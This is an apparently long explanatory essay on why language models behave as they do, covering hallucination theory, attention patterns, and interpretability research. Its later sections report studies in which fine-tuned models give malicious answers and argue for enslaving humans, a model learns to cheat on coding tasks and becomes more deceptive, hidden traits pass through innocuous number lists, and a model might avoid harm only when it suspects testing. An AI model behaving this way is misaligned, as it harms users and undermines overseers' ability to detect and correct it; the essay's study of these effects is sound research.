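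Reasoning also helps models count letters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

Both models read tokens, so tokens can't explain why V3 failed and R1 succeeded. They do help explain why a network that writes good essays makes mistakes with letters at all. In Skow's terms, reading tokens is a background condition, a reason why a lack of spelling practice leads to miscounting. It doesn't make the error inevitable, because a network that reads tokens can count letters if it has had enough practice or works through the word in steps.

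### What an architecture forces

Some architectures do make errors unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from only the two before it. Suppose the correct ending of "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and the correct ending of "He lost it and was completely out of" is "his mind". A trigram model has only "out of" to go on in both cases, so it must give "her" the same probability, *q*, each time. Even if it never chooses any other word, its average error rate on the two sentences is

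½ × (1 − *q*) + ½ × *q* = ½

More training data would change *q* but not the error rate. Here the architecture constrains the model, so we can explain why it gets half of these sentences wrong without looking at its data or weights.

A transformer can use much more of the text, but it has a fixed number of layers. Zhang and colleagues argue that counting one item at a time takes more steps as a string gets longer, so a transformer can't count a long enough string this way in a single pass. It can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, because each new token starts another pass. But the limit doesn't explain why models miscount the r's in "strawberry", since the word has ten letters and Zhang and colleagues think that large models have enough layers to count up to ten internally.

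Attention to the first token is a subtler case. In many transformers, attention heads give much of their attention to the first token of the text, even when it means very little. The usual explanation starts from softmax, the formula that turns a head's scores for the tokens, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, into weights:

weight on token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) ÷ (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

The weights always add up to 1. A head that has found nothing relevant can't turn them all down, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the weights unchanged. It can, however, put nearly all its weight on a token that contributes almost nothing to its output. Suppose a head scores one of four tokens 5 and the others 0. The first of these gets a weight of

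148.4 ÷ (148.4 + 3) ≈ 0.98

If the information the head takes from that token is close to zero, so is the head's output.

The first token is convenient for this because the causal mask only stops each position from attending to later ones, so every position in the text can attend to the first token.

Researchers have tested this explanation by changing the architecture. In work published in 2025, Xiangming Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that scores each token separately, without making the attention weights add up to 1. Attention didn't concentrate on the first token in models with up to 1 billion parameters. They also found that with softmax, this concentration emerges only after enough training. In another 2025 experiment, Zihan Qiu and colleagues kept softmax but added a gate that can reduce a head's output. The first token's average share of attention fell from about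 47% to about 5%.

Qiu and colleagues' result shows that softmax doesn't force a network to attend to its first token, because the weights still added up to 1. Softmax does prevent a head from giving little weight to every token. Without a gate, training produces another way for a head to contribute almost nothing, and the mask makes the first token a good place to put the unwanted weight. The explanation therefore has to include the absence of a gate, the mask and the training as well as softmax.

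The causal mask can also make a network favour early text. Take a text of four tokens and suppose every position attends equally to all the tokens it can see. After one layer, the first position contains only the first token, the second contains half of each of the first two, and so on. If the fourth position then averages all four positions in a second layer, the first token's share is

¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 52%

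The shares of the other three are 27%, 15% and 6%. Early tokens have larger shares because they reach the second layer by more routes. This simplified calculation leaves out the residual stream, positional information, and everything the network learns. Researchers have often found that models use material at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than material in the middle. The mask may help explain why models use the beginning better, but their better use of the end needs another explanation.

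### Why models invent facts

Models also produce plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame hallucinations on the training objective and the way developers score models. Their argument applies to any model trained to match the probabilities of its training text, whatever its architecture, so it is broader than the remark that a model only predicts the next token.

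Their main theorem relates producing true answers to recognising them. Suppose someone uses a model's probabilities to sort responses into valid and false ones. Half of the responses are valid ones, drawn from the training distribution, and half are false ones picked at random. The sorter accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/*N*, where *N* is the smallest number of possible false responses to any prompt. Let *v* be the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. Then

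error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − *v*/*N* − δ

The error rate is how often the model produces a false response. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted responses and the total the training distribution gives them.

The proof is short if there is only one prompt. Twice the sorting error equals the proportion of false responses that the sorter accepts plus the probability, in the training distribution, of the valid responses it rejects.

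- Each accepted false response has a probability above 1/*N* in the model. The proportion of false responses accepted is therefore no larger than the total probability that the model gives them.
- The training distribution contains no false responses, so everything it puts below the threshold is valid. This differs from the model's total below the threshold by at most δ. The model's total comes from rejected false responses and at most *v* valid ones, each with a probability of no more than 1/*N*.

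Adding these together gives

2 × sorting error ≤ error rate + *v*/*N* + δ

which rearranges into the theorem.

A birthday question has 364 false dates and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", so *v*/*N* is about 0.005. If the sorting error were 20% and δ were 0.02, the model would have to give false answers at least 37% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also derive a simpler estimate for arbitrary facts like birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

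The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors and that training prompts and test prompts come from the same distribution. Neither assumption is realistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect real data to make the errors worse. The meaning of "false" also matters. An earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as anything in the document distribution, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it said something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2025 theorem lets us define errors as actual falsehoods, provided the training data has none.

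The most important condition is that δ is small, which is a weak form of calibration. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never says anything false, but its δ is large, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gives the accepted responses too much or too little probability in total, scaling all their probabilities slightly down or up would reduce the loss, so training hasn't reached a minimum.

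This part of the argument resembles Fisher's account of the sex ratio. Training pushes the model towards calibration from many different starting points, so the details of a particular run don't matter much. Once δ is small, the inequality constrains every architecture. This training pressure and the inequality together explain why a pretrained model makes some errors of this kind, but not why it gave one wrong date rather than another.

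Post-training can move a model away from calibration, so the theorem doesn't show that a finished chatbot has to invent facts. Chatbots still invent them, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

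Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and take away *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, and a guess that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of

0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3

so it's better to admit doubt. The arithmetic shows what the best strategy is under each scoring rule. It doesn't show how much of any model's hallucination comes from this scoring. Training the same model under both rules would test that.

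### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described part of the mechanism that determines whether one trained model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers a question. They found a circuit that is active by default and makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question concerns someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar names inhibit this circuit, and the model answers. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model declined to answer.

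The researchers then activated the features for known answers, or inhibited the ones behind the refusal, and the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The model can also make something up without any intervention, when a familiar name switches off the refusal but the model has learned little else about the person. The interventions are good evidence that these features control whether Haiku answers, but the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and they studied a small number of prompts.

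The theorem explains why a calibrated pretrained model produces falsehoods at all. The circuit helps explain why Haiku invents something about one person and declines to answer about another. Both accounts can be true, just as cold air and evolutionary history can both explain why Mayr's warbler left. The default refusal couldn't be predicted from the theorem alone, and knowing only the circuit wouldn't explain why other models with different mechanisms also invent facts.

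The circuit fits less well with the claim about scoring. If developers trained a model only to get the highest score on tests that never reward "I don't know", we would expect it to guess by default. Haiku declines by default, so its training must have encouraged that somehow. A general reward for guessing therefore can't by itself explain when Haiku guesses. This doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who accept that post-training can reduce hallucination.

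The accounts can also lead to different predictions when used to explain a particular answer. Researchers could ask Haiku for the birthdays of people whose dates of birth each appeared once in its training data, some with very familiar names and others with obscure ones. If only the rarity of the fact mattered, Haiku would invent dates about equally often for both groups. If the circuit determines the response, Haiku should invent dates more often for the familiar names and decline more often for the obscure ones.

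## What finding the mechanism adds

Researchers found the refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku without first knowing which training had produced it. In other cases they knew the training first and looked inside the model afterwards, so we can compare what they could predict or repair before and after they found the mechanism.

### From insecure code to villains

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for Python code with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes argued for enslaving humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did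 training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open models. They fine-tuned copies of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on good advice in the same fields. They asked each copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model grade the answers. The copies trained on harmful advice gave coherent but misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the field. No copy trained on good advice gave more than one such answer in 240.

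By Woodward's standard, this is already an explanation, because changing the advice changes the behaviour. It also gives developers a reason to keep such examples out of their data. But it leaves open why a habit of writing flawed code would spread to opinions about ruling the world.

The loss of safety training during fine-tuning can't fully explain emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also produced emergent misalignment in a reasoning model by rewarding it for bad answers. A reward carries far less information than a written example, which suggested to them that the model already contained something that training could easily strengthen.

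They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder that broke GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature in ordinary GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and weakening the feature in the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

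Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation much like the persona selection model. Strengthening a bad character from pretraining makes harmful advice more likely, which reduces the loss on the fine-tuning examples, but that character also does other bad things. This explanation is more informative than saying that the model "took on a villain's character", because it identifies a feature that researchers can measure and change. It is still a mechanism sketch, because different datasets produced different patterns of misbehaviour, no single feature reproduced any of these patterns, and the researchers did not trace how the features lead to particular words.

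### Earlier warnings and new repairs

The most useful result was that the toxic persona feature gave early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Their test of the model's answers detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code. The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which the test showed no misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model showed 0% misalignment on the same test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

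A developer who knew only that bad data causes misalignment could have checked the data more carefully, but could not have detected these changes by asking the same test questions. The comparison somewhat favours the feature, because the researchers chose it for its link to a kind of misbehaviour they already knew about. Finding a feature for an unknown problem would be harder.

The case that finding the mechanism leads to better repairs is weaker. Steering worked well in some of Vetter and colleagues' models. In Llama, strengthening a feature related to the assistant's role cut the misalignment caused by medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of its answers remained misaligned. With 120 examples of correct health advice, 0.5% did. Neither repair required knowing about the persona feature.

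Vetter and colleagues also found that a feature that can cause misalignment isn't always the one that did. They chose 126 features that looked relevant, and 25 of them produced misalignment when strengthened, while randomly chosen features almost never did. However, in Qwen and Gemma 2, weakening the feature that was best at producing misalignment did not reliably repair the misaligned models, which had probably become misaligned in some other way. The rise in a feature's activity during fine-tuning also didn't predict how well steering would work, so a list of the features that changed most is a poor substitute for testing them.

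### A taste for cats

Emergent misalignment at least begins with training examples that show something bad. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. The student becomes more likely to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal.

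The trait passed reliably only when the teacher and the student had started from the same model. If the numbers had contained information about cats that any model could learn, a student that started from a different model should have learned it too.

A toy example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a model has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Its number output depends on *w*₁ + *w*₂, and its liking for cats depends on *w*₁ alone. The teacher is a copy whose *w*₁ is higher by 1, so it likes cats more and its number output is higher by 1. A student that starts from the original weights has to raise *w*₁ + *w*₂ by 1 to imitate the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent raises each weight by ½, so the student ends up with half the teacher's extra liking for cats. If the student had instead started with *w*₂ higher by 1, it would already produce the teacher's numbers, so training would change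 nothing and the student would not come to like cats more.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for a teacher whose weights have changed slightly. It doesn't exactly fit the experiment with the lists, where the teacher's liking for cats came from an instruction, not from a change to its weights. But the toy example shows that the same data can teach a trait to one network and not to another. An explanation has to include how the student's weights connect numbers with cats, which no one could find by studying only the numbers.

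Later work showed which numbers carried the trait. Nief and colleagues cite experiments by Simon Schrodi and colleagues, who identified the points in the lists where the teacher and the student would have predicted different tokens. When the researchers left those tokens out of the student's training, the effect disappeared. The data did matter, but finding the important part required comparing two models.

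Nief and colleagues examined the student's internals. They mostly used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how complex it can be. In one experiment on a Qwen model, with wolves in place of cats, the student initially mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. This rose to 50.4% at rank 32, but the rate was only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. In their main experiments, the effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

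The effect also depended on the standing instruction, which during fine-tuning had said that the student was Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Removing that instruction lowered the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. To find out why, the researchers switched the trained addition on and off at different tokens. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when the addition was active only at the word "Qwen", and the effect was very weak when the addition was active everywhere else. Fine-tuning had apparently made the student's own name a cue for the effect.

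This finding explains how a developer could miss the trait by asking about favourite animals with a different standing instruction, and wrongly conclude that the numbers were harmless. The title's claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA is less certain, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

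### Tracing a part of the model to its data

Training data attribution usually starts from an output, but *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) starts from a part of the network. It uses the influence function with an *f* that measures how well one attention head performs its role, and includes only that head's weights in the calculation.

Their main example is the induction head, which copies patterns from earlier in a text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and "Harry" appears again, the head makes "Potter" more likely. In four small Pythia models, the researchers looked for the training examples that most helped such heads to form. Many were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and apparently meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". When the researchers repeated part of the training without the most influential examples, which made up at most 10% of the data, the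 heads formed later. Duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random examples had little effect.

This connects the upstream cause to the mechanism and tests the connection by experiment. Developers can also use the results. The researchers used the influential examples for the smallest model, which has 14 million weights, to derive rules for generating artificial text. Adding this text raised the induction score of a model with 160 million weights from 0.508 to 0.558. Artificial text based on the larger model's own influential examples raised it only to 0.521.

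The induction heads eventually became about as strong without those examples as with them. They continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the training examples during the critical period. The repetitive documents explain when the heads appeared, but almost any large collection of text seems enough to explain why they appeared at all.

Researchers have long suspected that induction heads help models learn from examples in a prompt, and in these experiments that ability rose and fell with the heads. Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence, but the experiments don't fully isolate the effect of the heads because repetitive text might also improve the ability in other ways, as they acknowledge.

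Another way to connect training data to a model's behavior is to trace training examples to a simplified model of a decision. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used 75 features of a small Llama model to predict how inclined it was to refuse a request. They then estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the weight of each feature in that prediction. One example taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, but also the link between refusal and questions about religious and ethnic groups.

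The researchers removed examples that seemed to mainly affect the wrong features, with people reviewing the list. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on 200 test prompts rose from 79.5% to 84.0%, a gain of nine correct decisions. The original model had scored 85.0%, though it refused fewer of the harmful requests. The researchers ran the training once and didn't test removing random examples for comparison, so the gain may have had little to do with their method. Their 75 features also predicted refusals with only 64% to 70% accuracy.

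Vetter and colleagues traced persona features back to text, and their result should make people cautious about blaming documents just because they look relevant. They searched a million web pages for those that most activated the features behind misalignment, and found many about villains, domination and abuse. They removed web clutter from the pages, added a suitable question to each, and fine-tuned the models on them. They also had another model write new questions and answers on the same themes. The table gives the highest misalignment rates for Gemma 3, with results for medical advice for comparison.

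| Fine-tuning examples | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good medical advice | 0% | 1% |
| Subtly harmful medical advice | 35% | 5% |
| Web pages written by people | 5% | 32% |
| AI-written answers based on those pages | 10% | 10% |

AI-written answers based on random web pages produced 4% at most, so the themes contributed something. But the original pages mostly made the model incoherent. Perhaps fine-tuning works mainly by attaching an existing character to the assistant's role, which a story about a villain doesn't do. The experiment can't show what created the character, because the million pages came from an open collection, not Gemma's training data, and a page that strongly activates a feature may not have helped to form it.

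### When reading the activations doesn't help

If internal detail improves our understanding of a model's behaviour, it should help us predict what the model will do when its prompt changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called CHIVE, which gives a model thousands of prompts, many from real users, and looks for odd replies. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the odd behaviour still occurs.

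In one case, Gemma 3 was asked to explain a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`, and in 26 of 30 replies it misstated the range of numbers the function would return. The input names caused most of these errors. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 replies contained the error.

The researchers turned such results into questions about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to answer them, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading the model's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two put information from the activations into ordinary language.

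None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for two models under study and for predictors from three companies. It didn't change when another AI spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. The tools sometimes supplied a helpful clue and sometimes a misleading one. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, without connecting them. When there was a causal relationship, one of the language tools explicitly stated it only 0.6% of the time.

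This is strong evidence against inferring causes from what is active inside a model, but it doesn't count against the steering experiments on persona features. Karvonen and colleagues let their predictors read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The test also covered only the effects of changing prompts, so a tool that failed it could still help detect that a dataset has made a model more deceptive.

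In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the study, co-author Samuel Marks calls the test fair and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools. But he had expected them to be most useful where experiments on behaviour are difficult. For example, a model might avoid harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested. Checking this by experiment would require a scenario that the model finds completely realistic, and it's hard to build one in which an AI could kill a person.

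That is a good reason to keep developing the tools. But if researchers can't check a conclusion by experiment, they have to rely on the tool's record in cases they can check. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such readings as only suggestive. They apply this advice to Anthropic's reports on its models, which often include statements about what a model believed or knew.

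A reader of the forum version offered another explanation for the result, which nobody has yet tested. Some odd behaviours may come directly from patterns in the training data, with little processing for a tool to detect. In one case, a model's choice of television programme depended on which one came first in a list, perhaps because most such lists on the web start with the best. If so, pointing out the pattern in the training data could be more helpful than describing the activations.

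### Recovering a rule the model hides

In CHIVE, nobody knows the full cause of a behaviour in advance. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) chose the cause themselves. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed its own hidden rule, which used one to four of those pieces. A third of the copies learned to give their true reasons, a third to give false ones, and the rest to give none.

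Another model saw ten decisions, tried to work out the rule behind them, and used its guess to predict new ones. Its average accuracy was as follows.

| Extra information | No reasons given | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
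| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model gave its true reasons, reading them worked best. Otherwise, the most useful method was relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each piece of information contributed to the decision. The sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing were no better than having no tool.

Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason. In one of their scenarios, whether a piece of information belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in sparse autoencoder scores. The autoencoder could show that the model represented a car's colour without showing whether the colour affected its decision.

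Critics can point out that this was an easy test, with a small model and simple rules, so the failures are worrying. Defenders of the tools could reply that fine-tuning a model on an artificial rule may not produce features that a sparse autoencoder finds well. That is possible, but it would also limit what we can conclude from the tools' earlier successes, because many of them came from models that researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations and improved on relevance patching by only one or two percentage points.

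### Several circuits for one behaviour

The dead salmon paper's example of two interchangeable components showed that more than one circuit can fit the same network. To see how far this problem goes, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could examine every possible circuit. One learned the function XOR, whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, such as

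(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 circuits within it that gave the right answer by themselves. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average as a series of logical steps, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also started from the two formulas and looked for neurons that matched the steps. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways, even when the researchers altered the neurons to check that they had the same effect as the corresponding steps.

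Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one.

These results challenge Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that an explanation that passes strict tests of this kind is very unlikely to be badly wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the tests were not strict enough. A formula could pass by matching a few neurons and ignoring the rest, whereas they want an explanation to predict the activations at every layer. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. That might eliminate many of the rival explanations, but nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

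Another reply is that having several explanations is harmless if each lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for an engineer who only wants to change its output today. It is riskier for someone who needs to know what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs, because rival mechanisms may produce different outputs there, as the two rules for forming questions did.

Large language models might not have the same problem as tiny networks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the problem in three models with between 1 billion and 1.7 billion weights. The questions needed two steps. To name the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*, for example, a model has to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question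 whose answer was the intermediate one, here "Simba". The models then usually gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, "Scar". Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons. For *The Lion King*, four neurons were enough in one model, while the other two models needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two sets with no neurons in common could each do so. This differs from the XOR result because both sets can really change the answer, just as lightning and a cigarette can each set fire to a barn. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds that averaging over many examples can combine several mechanisms into one apparent circuit.

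In another experiment, Yavuz tested a model on questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference, because the neurons were nearly equally active for every question. The model's answers depended on these neurons, but their activity didn't explain why it answered "Paris" rather than "Stockholm".
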